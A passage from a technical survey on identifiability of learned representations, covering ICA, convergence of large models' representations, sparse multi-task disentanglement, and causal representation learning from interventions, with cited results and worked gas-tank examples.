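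Nelson and colleagues scored how exclusively each coordinate tracked one factor on four sets of images with known factors. Applying ICA to an ordinary autoencoder raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialised method. But on photographs of a real robot, this approach scored 0.44 and a specialised method scored 0.51. They also used the known factors to choose the training settings.

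Nelson and colleagues then applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. Biologists want to know whether switching off a gene changes a cell's appearance, but images also differ between laboratories, microscopes and batches. The team trained a classifier to separate altered cells from normal ones on 80% of the plates and tested it on the rest. Its score was how often it ranked an altered cell above a normal one, where guessing gives 0.5. For the gene MTOR, the score was 0.663 with the original representation, 0.690 after rescaling and 0.705 after ICA. A random rotation instead of ICA gave 0.679, so the choice of axes mattered. ICA improved on rescaling for all six genes, by between 0.004 and 0.025. These gains show that the new coordinates are useful, but they can't show that ICA recovered the true biological factors, because nobody knows what those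 factors are.

### Do large models converge?

The models in these pairs were trained on the same data with the same objective. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the much bolder Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but the degree of convergence depends heavily on how we measure it.

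Huh and colleagues mainly compared representations by the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, they found the ten pictures closest to it in a vision model's representation and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model's, then counted how many of those pictures and captions belonged together. Chance would give an overlap of about 1%. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues used this method in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) and found an overlap of 13.5% between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, an average of 1.35 neighbours out of ten.

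When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between the vision and language models' nearest neighbours fell to 0.8%. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours in collections of millions. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another car in both models because nothing closer is available. In a large one, it may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model. However, the overlap stayed stable when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items at every collection size. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

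Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that an item's ten nearest neighbours cover a smaller region in a larger collection, so part of the fall in overlap comes from comparing the models at a finer scale. In their measurements, each doubling of the collection reduced the typical overlap by about a third between vision and language models, by 14% between vision models, and by less than 1% between language models that differed only in their random seed. Repeated runs of one design therefore agree even on fine detail.

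Another popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items. It equals 1 if one representation is a rotated and evenly rescaled copy of the other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA is biased toward large networks. With a limited number of items, even unrelated representations get a positive score, which rises with their width. Depth also raises scores because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs.

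To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one model many times, repeated the whole calculation each time, and counted only how far the real score exceeded what shuffling usually produced. After this correction, the correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for nearest-neighbour overlap. They concluded that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

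Shi and colleagues found that this correction can create new problems when applied to the best-matching layers. Across three sizes of the LLaMA-1 language model, it changed the rank correlation between CKA and size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed middle or final layers instead, the trend kept its original direction after correction in all four model families they studied. It is therefore still unclear whether models are converging on distances as well as neighbours.

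### What agreement can show

Because none of these measures compares a representation with the true latent factors, they can provide evidence of statistical identifiability but not of structural identifiability. *Convergence Without Understanding* shows that models can have similar representations even when they have learned little about the world.

In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), randomly initialised language models had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Network width affects CKA, so the gap may mean little. But the untrained models had learned nothing, so their high score must come from their shared architecture and the inputs.

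The training procedure can also determine whether runs agree. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, whose task fixes the representation only up to a linear map. Without any penalty on the weights, none of the 48 pairs at each sample size met their standards for matching neighbours, distances or CKA, and neither did any of 500 pairs in the limit of unlimited data. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pairs reliably met all three standards with 4,096 or more examples. The task was the same, so the agreement came from the penalty rather than from more information in the data.

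Agreement between vision and language models is better evidence about the world, because pictures and text have less in common as raw data. But people choose which pictures to publish and write the captions, so the models may both have learned human categories. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence also fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures without converging on reality.

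Two models can score as perfectly similar and still represent different concepts, as the two gas alarms show. On the records from the sealed tank, a representation of pressure and a representation of temperature give every record the same neighbours and the same relative distances, so their neighbour overlap and their CKA both equal 1.

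## How many different tasks does it take to separate individual concepts?

Varied labels can determine a representation up to a linear map, but each coordinate may still mix factors such as temperature and pressure. If a model learns many tasks that each depend on only a few factors, the heads need more weights with mixed coordinates than with the true ones. Training that penalises extra weights can then recover individual factors from outcome labels alone.

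### Counting weights

Let t and p be the temperature and pressure of a gas, as before. Some tasks depend only on temperature, such as predicting y = 3t, and others only on pressure, such as predicting y = −2p. In the true coordinates, each task needs one non-zero weight. Now rotate the coordinates by 45°:

u = (t + p)/√2, v = (p − t)/√2.

Since t = (u − v)/√2 and p = (u + v)/√2, every task now needs two weights. Both coordinate systems give the same predictions, so the only reason to prefer the true coordinates is that they need fewer weights.

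This advantage disappears if every task depends on both factors. Let y = at + bp, where a and b vary freely from task to task. The weights on u and v are (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2, which are both non-zero unless a = b or a = −b, so both systems generally need two weights per task. If the only tasks are t + p and t − p, the rotated coordinates need one weight per task and the true ones need two, so choosing the system with fewer weights would select the wrong one.

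### The theorem

In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) proved a general version. All tasks share one representation, and each task has its own linear head. The learner is not given a task's support, which is the set of factors with non-zero weights in its true head. Training looks for the representation that predicts best across all tasks when each learned head can use no more coordinates than that task's true head. Under several conditions on the tasks, the learned representation matches the true factors up to order and scale.

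The proof first shows that sufficiently varied tasks fix the representation up to an invertible linear map, much as varied class labels do. It then counts non-zero weights. Each factor can be paired with a different coordinate that helps to express it, and almost every task that uses the factor must give that coordinate a non-zero weight. If the coordinate paired with temperature also helps to express pressure, as u does above, then tasks that need only pressure must use that coordinate too. This pushes the number of non-zero weights above the true total, which the constraint forbids, so each coordinate can help to express only one factor.

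Unlike most results in nonlinear ICA, the theorem allows correlated factors. It also allows inputs to contain details that no factor captures. The conditions on the factors and tasks are as follows:

- The distribution of the labels must determine the head's output.
- The factors must vary in as many independent directions as there are factors. They may be strongly correlated, but not perfectly, as temperature and pressure were in the sealed tank.
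- The tasks' weights must also span all those directions.
- For any two factors, some task must use the first without the second, and some task must use the second without the first.
- Among tasks with the same support, the weights must vary so freely that no fixed combination of them cancels out, except with probability zero.

The last condition is the most fragile. If each label is a single number, any finite list of tasks violates it as soon as one task uses two factors. Lachapelle and colleagues give an example with three factors and the tasks z₁ + z₂, z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃. Suppose the learned coordinates h are related to the factors by

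z₁ = 3h₁ − h₂ − h₃

z₂ = −h₁ + h₂ + 3h₃

z₃ = h₁ + 3h₂ + h₃.

The tasks become 2h₁ + 2h₃, 4h₁ + 2h₂ and 4h₂ + 4h₃. Each still needs only two weights, although every factor is now a mixture of all three coordinates. Adding the task z₁ + 2z₂ would rule out this mixture, because that task equals h₁ + h₂ + 5h₃, which needs three weights. The theorem rules out all such coincidences by assuming infinitely many tasks.

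### Tests on images with known factors

Training with a penalty on the exact number of non-zero weights is intractable, so Lachapelle and colleagues penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values instead, which pushes many weights to zero. They used 3D Shapes, a set of artificial images with six factors: the hues of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. Each task had 50 images, and its label was a weighted sum of the factors plus noise. Each factor had a 50% chance of being in a task's support, and the researchers generated new tasks throughout training.

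They paired each learned coordinate with a factor and averaged the absolute correlations, so that 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale.

| Correlation between factors | Penalty on the heads | Mean correlation with true factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | absolute values | 0.99 |
| 0 | none | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | absolute values | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | squares | 0.79 |

Unless the penalty was very strong, all the methods recovered the factors up to a linear map, so the differences in the table come from the choice of axes. Applying linear ICA after training with squared penalties can also find the axes, but it did much worse when the factors were strongly correlated, because ICA assumes they are independent.

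The researchers also tested cases that violated the theorem's conditions. When the factors always appeared in the same pairs, recovery got worse but remained reasonably good. When every task used all six factors, the absolute-value penalty did worse than the squared one. But recovery hardly suffered when every weight was non-zero and many were small, so tasks don't have to ignore most factors completely.

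These results depend on choosing a suitable penalty strength. Lachapelle and colleagues reported results for the strength that best recovered the true factors, which a practitioner would not have.

Separate factors help when a new task has few examples. In a simulation with 100 factors, five of which mattered, a sparse head on the true factors explained more than half the variance in the labels after 25 examples, while the alternatives explained almost none. It reached its best performance with 50 examples, compared with 150 for a sparse head on mixed coordinates. The advantage shrank when more factors mattered.

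Lachapelle and colleagues then tried sparse heads on miniImageNet, a collection of photographs. Each task was to distinguish five classes after seeing five examples of each. The heads reached about 30% sparsity without losing accuracy on new tasks. This suggests that the tasks don't need the whole representation, but the experiment didn't test whether the features match real factors.

### When the number of factors is unknown

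Even with a sparse head, a representation can split or duplicate factors if it has more coordinates than the world has factors. If two coordinates both encode temperature, half the tasks can use one and half the other, and each task still needs only one weight. *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning* (Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a second penalty that encourages tasks to reuse the same coordinates. Its theorem covers an unknown number of factors but assumes the factors are independent.

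They tested the sparsity and sharing penalties on simple shapes with three relevant factors, using a representation with six coordinates. The 18 fixed tasks formed two groups, and each task used two factors, one of which was common to all the tasks. They measured disentanglement with a score that reaches 100 when each coordinate tracks a single factor. The score was 27.8 without penalties, 71.9 with the sparsity penalty alone and 98.8 with both. Too strong a sharing penalty spoiled the result by making the tasks rely on too few coordinates. Lachapelle and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain the success with both penalties, because no task used either of the other factors without the common one.

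In another experiment, Fumero and colleagues trained identical networks on random yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether an image shows a big object on the left, some with the penalties and some without.

| Images | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties | Disentanglement without penalties | Disentanglement with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 94.4% | 95.8% | 16.6 | 69.9 |
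| 3D Shapes | 96.2% | 95.8% | 44.4 | 87.7 |
| SmallNORB | 96.1% | 95.6% | 16.5 | 55.8 |
| Cars | 99.8% | 99.8% | 60.5 | 92.3 |

An overseer who saw only the accuracies would have no reason to prefer either version.

The penalties also helped with real photographs. On Waterbirds, where backgrounds can mislead a classifier, they raised accuracy for landbirds on water from 52% to 73%. But Fumero and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure disentanglement on real data, that their assumptions probably fail there, and that a single set of true factors may not exist.

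### How many tasks are enough?

The number of tasks needed depends on which condition is hardest to meet. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (Chen, Horwood and colleagues, 2023) proves that m regression tasks with linearly independent weights are enough to recover m factors up to a linear map.

The condition on supports can require even fewer distinct tasks. For example, four tasks can separate six factors. Four tasks form six pairs, so we can assign each factor to a different pair. For any two factors, each then appears in at least one task that the other doesn't. Similarly, 12 tasks can separate up to 924 factors if we assign each factor to a different set of six tasks.

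Supports chosen at random are less efficient. If each of m factors has probability q of being in a task's support, Lachapelle and colleagues show that the chance of failing the condition after T independent supports is at most

m(m − 1)(1 − q(1 − q))ᵀ.

Suppose each task depends on each factor independently with probability q. With six factors and q = 1/2, 28 tasks give a more than 99% chance that, for any two factors, each appears in some task without the other. With 768 factors and q = 1%, reaching the same chance takes about 1,800 tasks.

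The remaining difficulty is that weights can cancel each other by accident. This can't happen in tasks that use only one factor, so m such tasks, one per factor, are enough for m factors. But if a task's label is three times the temperature, training on it amounts to training on temperature labels, so this solution comes close to concept supervision.

*Sparsity regularization via tree-structured environments for disentangled representations* (Layne, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) requires only the differences between related tasks to be sparse. Its motivating example is predicting disease from gene activity in different cell types, whose family tree is known. Every task may use all the factors, but the weight of at most one factor changes along each branch of the tree, and every factor's weight must change somewhere. For five factors, one initial task and five variants can meet these conditions.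 In a simulation with five factors and a tree with 128 leaves, the mean correlation between the learned and true factors was 0.98 when one weight changed per branch, and it fell gradually as more weights changed at once. When no weights changed, it was 0.52.

The network's architecture can also replace a sparsity penalty. Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026), in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, study factors that take a few distinct values, such as shape or colour. They divide a layer into groups of units, and in each group the most active unit outputs 1 and the others output 0. This rules out rotations, which would produce other values. They proved that if the groups match the factors and the network predicts the exact probabilities for enough varied tasks, the layer recovers every factor, up to the order of the factors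 and the naming of their values. By their count, the number of tasks should be at least the total number of values.

One experiment used five factors with five possible values each, for 25 values in total. With 25 tasks, two of five training runs solved every task perfectly, and both recovered the factors. With 20 tasks, three runs did both. In theory, 20 suitable tasks should be enough, because a factor must take its fifth value if the other four are ruled out, which leaves only 5 × 4 = 20 free numbers. With fewer than 20 tasks, training never reached optimal performance, so the experiment doesn't show whether a perfect solution would have recovered the factors.

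The method was less reliable on images. With 50 tasks, three of five runs recovered all 29 values, and the other two recovered 26 and 28. Gutheil and colleagues also added a sparsity penalty to the head because preliminary results without it were weaker.

Chen and colleagues object that earlier sparse methods, including that of Fumero and colleagues, used more than 100,000 tasks in experiments. The test with 18 tasks shows that so many are not always needed, at least with three factors. Chen and colleagues' method relies on causal structure instead. In each task, some factors influence the target and others are influenced by it, and these roles change between tasks. This can identify the factors up to order and scale with far fewer tasks, but the method assumes linear relations and Gaussian noise.

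### Comparing classes

Classes can separate concepts in a similar way. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) let each class depend on some concepts and not others, without assuming a particular formula for how concepts produce images. They use a penalty to keep the number of links between classes and concepts as low as possible. They prove that comparing two classes separates the concepts found in only one class from all the concepts in the other.

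For example, sharks are sleek predators and turtles have shells. Comparing the two separates "shell" from the shark's concepts, but separating "sleek" from "predator" requires another class, such as a sleek animal that doesn't hunt. To separate all the concepts that depend on class, the classes without any given concept must together include every other concept. This is essentially the condition that Lachapelle and colleagues place on the supports of tasks. Dog breeds may not meet this condition because they share features such as fur and barking.

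This approach can separate some concepts even when the classes are too similar to separate every concept. But it requires more than outcome supervision, because the model must reproduce the whole distribution of images in each class. The class therefore serves as an auxiliary variable, as in nonlinear ICA. The concepts must also be independent within each class. The theorem doesn't cover an ordinary classifier, which only predicts the class from the image.

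In simulations with up to six class-dependent concepts, Zheng and colleagues recovered the concepts better when the structural conditions held. They also trained a model on pictures of clothes and found coordinates that, judged by eye, appeared to control a pullover's sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width.

### Does training a general-purpose model meet these conditions?

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) studies a system that receives noisy measurements of D hidden quantities and answers yes-or-no questions about whether weighted sums of those quantities exceed thresholds. If there are at least D questions and their weights span all D directions, the correct probabilities for the answers determine the best estimate of every hidden quantity. With a standard output function, a linear readout of the system's internal state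 can approximately recover that estimate. The paper suggests that the huge variety of tasks language models learn, from translation to arithmetic, may explain why they encode concepts that people recognise.

Noise is essential here because without it each correct probability is 0 or 1, which shows which side of the threshold the sum is on but not how far away it is. In experiments with two quantities, a linear readout of a recurrent network explained 96% of the variance in a region that the readout had not been trained on. Small GPT-2-style transformers did almost perfectly whenever there were at least D questions.

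Yet single units in both kinds of network responded to both quantities. Vafidis and colleagues call the representations disentangled because the quantities lay along nearly perpendicular directions. Rotating a representation preserves the angle between those directions, so this property is much weaker than having one coordinate per factor. Training on many tasks therefore doesn't identify individual coordinates unless something else favours the right axes.

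Ordinary training has no explicit penalty on the number of concepts that each prediction uses. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which does not change when we rotate the representation and the head together. With a suitable penalty, real tasks might well be sparse enough, given how well Lachapelle and colleagues' method handled many small weights. But the tasks would also have to separate the concepts that an overseer cares about. To distinguish "true" from "convincing to graders", some task must depend on truth but not on persuasiveness, and another must depend on persuasiveness but not on truth. Adding more tasks in which both affect the verdict won't help.

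For some purposes, it is enough to separate groups of concepts. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) aims to separate the variables relevant to a given task from the others in a model's latent state. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to reward models, which learn from human ratings to score a language model's answers. It treats each human labeller as a separate task and assumes that the labeller's rating is a weighted sum of a few factors, plus noise. Some factors reflect the answer's quality, while others, such as its length, are irrelevant.

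Under conditions adapted from the theorem on sparse tasks, Ng and colleagues proved that the ratings are enough to identify the group of factors that all labellers share, but not the individual factors within it. The labellers' weights must span as many independent directions as there are factors. If every labeller cares about all the factors that reflect quality, and no irrelevant factor affects every labeller's ratings, the shared group contains exactly what the reward model should use. This theorem has not been tested experimentally, because the experiments used a different version of the method, in which the irrelevant attribute is known in advance. If every labeller prefers longer answers, length becomes part of the shared group, and no one could tell from the ratings that it doesn't belong there. Adding labellers with the same preference would not change this, but in theory a single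 labeller who ignored length would remove it from the group.

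## What do interventions and changes of environment add?

Sparse tasks can separate two factors when some tasks depend on one of them and not on the other. An analyst can also separate factors by changing the process that produces the data, for example by heating the gas in a tank. Causal representation learning studies what such changes reveal when the latent factors influence one another. Each factor has a mechanism, a rule that sets its value from its direct causes and random noise. An unknown mixing function turns the factors into the observed data. An intervention changes the mechanism of one factor and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

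Nonlinear ICA usually assumes that the factors are independent, at least given an auxiliary variable. That assumption fails here, because hot gas tends to have a high pressure. Searching for independent factors can even lead to the wrong ones.

### A tank with two factors

Suppose the temperature t is a standard normal variable and the pressure is p = t + e, where e is an independent standard normal variable representing changes in the gas supply. Two sensors each record an unknown weighted sum of t and p. Any such sum is also a weighted sum of t and e, so a model with the factors t and e fits the records as well as one with t and p. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, call such an alternative model a "spurious ICA solution". One always exists, because we can describe any such system by its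 independent noise variables instead of its causal factors. They argue that the causal factors are special because interventions act on them.

If engineers make the temperature vary more widely, the spread of t grows and e stays the same, so both models still fit. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives a numerical example of the same problem.

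Now suppose a regulator sets the pressure at random, with variance 1, independently of the temperature. Since e is p − t, e now has a covariance of −1 with t, so two factors that were independent in the rival model have become dependent. An intervention may remove a factor's dependence on its causes but may not add new dependencies, so the rival model no longer fits.

However, another pair of factors, a = 2p − t and b = p + 2t, is still possible. Without the regulator, a = t + 2e and b = 3t + e, which are correlated. With the regulator, their covariance is 2 − 2 = 0, and a has variance 5 in both cases. The records therefore look as if a causes b and the regulator cuts that link. Making the temperature vary more widely rules this pair out, because it changes both the distribution of a and the way b depends on a. Only t and p fit all three sets of records, up to order and scale.

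### What the main theorems require

The regulator performs a perfect intervention, which removes the influence of a factor's causes but leaves its value random. A soft intervention may change just the strength of that influence. Squires and colleagues proved that, if the mixing and the causal relations are both linear, data collected without interventions and data from one perfect intervention per factor are together enough to identify the factors. In the worst case, the factors can't be identified if even one of them is never intervened on.

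The proof relies on comparing conditions. If the noise is Gaussian, each mechanism contributes one squared term to the log-density of the data, and the terms for unchanged mechanisms cancel when we subtract one condition from another. For the regulator, this leaves

log p_regulated(x) − log p_undisturbed(x) = ½(p − t)² − ½p².

The difference contains two squares because pressure normally has a cause. It contains only one square for a factor without causes, so the analyst can find those factors first and work downstream from them.

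Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues extended the result to nonlinear mixing in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023). They still assumed that the factors depend on one another linearly and have Gaussian noise, so the difference in log-densities remains quadratic in the factors. They proved that any two models that fit all the conditions must agree up to a linear map, which the earlier argument for linear mixing then removes.

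The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues assumes no particular formula for either the mixing or the mechanisms. For three or more factors, it requires two different perfect interventions on each. The analyst must know which two datasets belong together, but not which factor they target. Dividing the density of one dataset in the pair by that of the other gives

p₁(x)/p₂(x) = q₁(v)/q₂(v),

where v is the targeted factor, and q₁ and q₂ are its distributions under the two interventions. Everything else cancels, including the effect of the mixing. A rival model must produce the same ratio from one of its own factors. If the ratio always rises or always falls with v, then v is a function of that rival factor alone. With undisturbed data and only one intervention, the ratio would also contain the causes of v. For just two factors, one intervention on each is still enough, unless the mechanisms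 happen to match in a finely tuned way.

Before-and-after examples are more informative than separate datasets. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) studies pairs that show the same system before and after a random perfect intervention whose target need not be labeled. The noise stays fixed for every factor except the targeted one.

| Mixing | Relations among factors | Data required | Must the targets be known? | What remains ambiguous |
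|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | Undisturbed data and one perfect intervention per factor | No | Order and scale |
| Linear | Linear | Undisturbed data and one soft intervention per factor | No | The factors remain mixed, but the analyst learns which are upstream of which |
| Any smooth invertible function | Linear, with Gaussian noise | Undisturbed data and one perfect intervention per factor | No | Order and scale |
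| Any smooth invertible function | No fixed formula | Two different perfect interventions per factor | No, but the analyst must know which datasets form a pair | Order, and an invertible function of each factor |
| Any smooth invertible function | No fixed formula | Before-and-after examples that cover every factor | No, but the analyst must know which examples form a pair | Order, and an invertible function of each factor |

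Interventions could also find the individual factors after training on varied labels has removed the curved distortions. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) separates linearly mixed factors using interventions that may change several factors at once. It proposes this as a second stage after methods that recover the factors only up to a linear map, including the training on many labels that Roeder and colleagues analysed.

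### What stays the same between conditions

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) explains these results together, based on what stays the same across datasets. Suppose several datasets share some property of a group of factors, such as the factors' exact values in before-and-after pairs, or their distribution in datasets from different interventions. An encoder must keep all the information about the group, and its output must have the same property in every dataset.

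If no function that also depends on other factors could pass this test, the encoder recovers the group up to an invertible function of the whole group. Its representation of the group may still mix the factors within it, but does not depend on factors outside it. To isolate a single factor, the analyst needs an invariance that applies to that factor alone. The factors that vary are generally not identifiable, although they can be if they are independent of the group and the encoder loses no information.

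Yao and colleagues show that 30 earlier results are special cases of this principle. One is Lachapelle and colleagues' theorem on sparse tasks, where the invariance comes from factors that several tasks use. The analyst usually has to know in advance which datasets share a property, but not the property's exact form.

The shared property need not come from a real intervention. Yao and colleagues simulated three factors in a chain, where z₁ affects z₂ and z₂ affects z₃. They then replaced z₂ with unrelated random values but still generated z₃ from the original values. A real intervention on z₂ would have affected z₃ too. The replacement left the distributions of z₁ and z₃ unchanged, and an encoder trained to preserve them captured 86% and 87% of the variance in these two factors, but only 6.5% of the variance in z₂. Learning which factor causes which is a separate problem that often requires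 causal assumptions.

They also applied the principle to real videos of ants, to study whether exposure to a chemical changes how often ants groom each other. A classifier labelled each frame as grooming or not, and the researchers estimated the chemical's effect from its predictions. With ordinary training, the bias in the estimate was as large as the true effect. Adding a penalty for unequal losses across videos reduced the average bias to 20% of the effect when the penalty's strength was well chosen, but too strong a penalty made the results worse. The only information used in training beyond the outcome labels was which video each frame came from. This information can therefore improve an estimate, but nobody knew the true factors, so the researchers couldn't check whether the classifier had recovered them.

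### Recovering only the concepts that matter

Changing every factor is unrealistic when the world has thousands of them. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, therefore try to recover only a few chosen concepts. They define a concept as a direction a in the latent space, so that its value for a latent vector z is a·z. Their data consist of one unfiltered dataset and several filtered ones, each selected because one or more concepts had roughly a certain value. If the selection error is Gaussian with variance σ², filtering for the value b changes the log-density of the data by

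−(a·z − b)²/(2σ²) + a constant.

The other directions do not appear in this difference, so the number of datasets needed depends on the number of chosen concepts, n, and not on the size of the latent space. Rajendran and colleagues proved that n + 2 datasets are typically enough, so seven are typically enough for five concepts, even if the latent space has 1,000 dimensions. As with sparse tasks, for any two concepts, each must appear in some dataset's filter without the other. For colour and size, four sets of images are enough: one unfiltered, one filtered for colour, one for size, and one for both at different values. Under the theorem, the datasets determine each chosen concept's value up to scale and a shift, but leave the rest of the representation undetermined.

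Filtering is not an intervention, because selecting records of hot tanks also selects high pressures, whereas a regulator breaks the link between temperature and pressure. The learner doesn't need to know which concepts each dataset was filtered for, but whoever prepared the dataset had to recognise them. This makes the method close to concept supervision, with labels for whole datasets instead of single examples.

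In simulations with two to four concepts and up to eight latent dimensions, a linear map from the learned values explained 94% to 99% of the variance in the true ones. Rajendran and colleagues then tried to get more truthful answers from LLaMA, an early open language model with seven billion parameters. An existing method takes a fixed vector, based on the average difference between true and false answers, and adds it to the model's activations. Their version gives more weight to examples that resemble the current question.

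| Method | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Next-token loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 25.7% | 2.16 |
| Random direction | 25.8% | 2.19 |
| Average difference | 28.8% | 2.41 |
| Weighted differences | 29.5% | 2.61 |

The weighted version scored 0.7 percentage points higher than the existing method, but it also disturbed the model's ordinary predictions more. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, because Rajendran and colleagues assumed that the model represented truth as a direction. It also required pairs of answers that someone had marked as true or false.

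Yi and colleagues describe what an incomplete set of conditions can still determine in concept modulation models. In one family of models, each condition favours concepts in a certain direction. If the observed conditions cover only some directions, the data determine the part of the concepts that lies in those directions, up to a linear map and a shift. The rest can differ arbitrarily between models that fit equally well.

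Models that agree on single interventions must sometimes agree on combinations of them too. If two interventions have different targets and each leaves all other mechanisms alone, performing both changes the log-density by the sum of their separate changes. Two models that agree on the undisturbed data, the data after heating alone, and the data after adjusting the pressure regulator alone must therefore also agree on the data when engineers do both.

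### Do the methods work on real systems?

Most of the evidence comes from simulations, where the results are often good. Buchholz and colleagues trained a network to distinguish images produced under interventions from undisturbed ones. Each image showed five balls, whose coordinates were the ten factors to be recovered. The mean correlation between learned and true factors was 0.94, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary variational autoencoder. Brehmer and colleagues used images of a simulated robot arm that could switch on lights, some of which affected other lights. Their method scored 0.97 out of 1 on disentanglement, while a similar model that assumed independent factors scored 0.34.

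Training can fail even when the theorem applies. In a test with linear mixing and interventions that did not shift the factors' means, Buchholz and colleagues' flexible network reached a mean correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.90 for a linear network. The factors were identifiable in principle, but training often failed to find the best solution. Brehmer and colleagues called their own setting "currently far from practical". Their method became less reliable beyond about ten factors and performed worse when the lights had discrete states instead of continuous brightness.

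Real data are harder still. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) built an optical experiment whose inputs they controlled, so they knew the true factors. They tested methods from several branches of the field, and none recovered the factors consistently. Most of the methods also failed on simpler, simulated data, so real-world complexity was not the only cause. Some methods relied heavily on common assumptions about the mixing function that did not hold in the real data.

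Few real datasets allow such a check. *CausalVerse* (2025) instead offers realistic simulations with known factors. These are harder than coloured shapes, but their designers still choose the factors.

The assumption of perfect interventions is also questionable. Squires and colleagues suggest that drugs that disrupt a single process in a cell might qualify, but concede that many drugs would not be so selective. They offer a statistical test for some consequences of the single-factor assumption in the linear case. They also fitted their model to gene activity in 90,000 lung cancer cells and showed that their method could recover the fitted model from data simulated with it. However, they used between one million and 100 million simulated samples, far more than the number of real cells.

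Sometimes an analyst cannot tell from the data that an intervention was imperfect. Suppose the engineers vary the temperature t and the gas supply e but never break the link between temperature and pressure p. An analyst who wrongly assumes perfect interventions on t and p will recover t and e, because changing the supply is a perfect intervention on e. The result will fit the data exactly, but an overseer who wanted a variable for pressure will have one for the gas supply instead.

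### Data that a developer could collect

The theorems apply to models trained to capture how data differ between conditions. They guarantee nothing about the concepts of a model already trained on outcomes alone, even if its training data came from many places.

Some of the necessary data are easy to collect. In a simulator, a developer can move one object, keep every other random choice the same, and record the scene before and after. Developers often know which hospital, camera or group of users a record came from, which may be enough to impose an invariance like the one in the ant study. They can also build filtered datasets whenever someone can recognise the concept. Perfect interventions on real machines or patients are harder to perform, and some would be unsafe.

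With text, the difficulty is changing only one factor at a time. A developer can ask a writer to lengthen an answer without changing anything else, but a longer answer usually makes more claims or explains them better. The before-and-after theorem doesn't apply when an edit changes several factors at once.

By itself, an outcome label on one example doesn't show which other examples share its mechanism, or what would have happened if one factor had been different. But labels become much more useful if the developer changes the inputs first. For the gas alarm, engineers could open the valve, heat the gas, and record whether the alarm should sound. The model that tracks pressure would get these new cases wrong, so even ordinary outcome training would penalize it. The same approach could separate "true" from "convincing to graders", but only if someone can tell which of two equally convincing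 answers is true.

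## Which of the equally accurate solutions does training choose?

If no one can heat the gas in the tank or open its valve, several solutions fit the training records equally well. Training returns one of them, and its inductive bias determines which. Part of this bias comes from the model class, the set of functions the developer allows the model to represent. A theorem can include this restriction in its assumptions. The rest comes from the training procedure, which reaches some of the allowed solutions more readily than others. Identifiability theory mostly leaves out the procedure's bias, so researchers have to measure it.

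### Restricting the mixing function

Nonlinear ICA has many rival solutions if the mixing function f can be any smooth invertible function. In their 2022 study of function classes, Buchholz and colleagues asked how many rivals remain if the derivative of f must meet certain conditions. The derivative describes how small changes in the factors change the data.

Requiring the map from factors to data to be conformal, meaning that it preserves angles, leaves few equally accurate solutions. Near any point, a conformal map only rotates or reflects the factors and rescales them all equally. Buchholz and colleagues proved that with three or more factors, at most one of them Gaussian and all with reasonably smooth distributions, the data determine the factors up to order, sign, a shift and one common scale. With two factors, the proof needs somewhat different conditions. The guarantee is strong because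 few maps are conformal. By a theorem of Liouville, a conformal map from a space of three or more dimensions to itself can only combine shifts, rotations, reflections, rescalings and inversions, which turn a sphere inside out. More maps qualify when the data have more dimensions than there are factors, as images do, and the result covers that case too.

A looser condition is that changing one factor always moves the data at right angles to the movement caused by changing any other. Polar coordinates meet this condition, because moving outwards is always perpendicular to moving around the centre. Each factor in these orthogonal-derivative maps can be stretched separately without breaking the condition, so the factors can at best be recovered up to their order and an invertible function of each. Even that can fail, because in a round Gaussian cloud of points, the horizontal and vertical positions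 are independent, and so are the distance and direction from the centre. Both pairs meet the condition, so the data cannot determine which pair is right.

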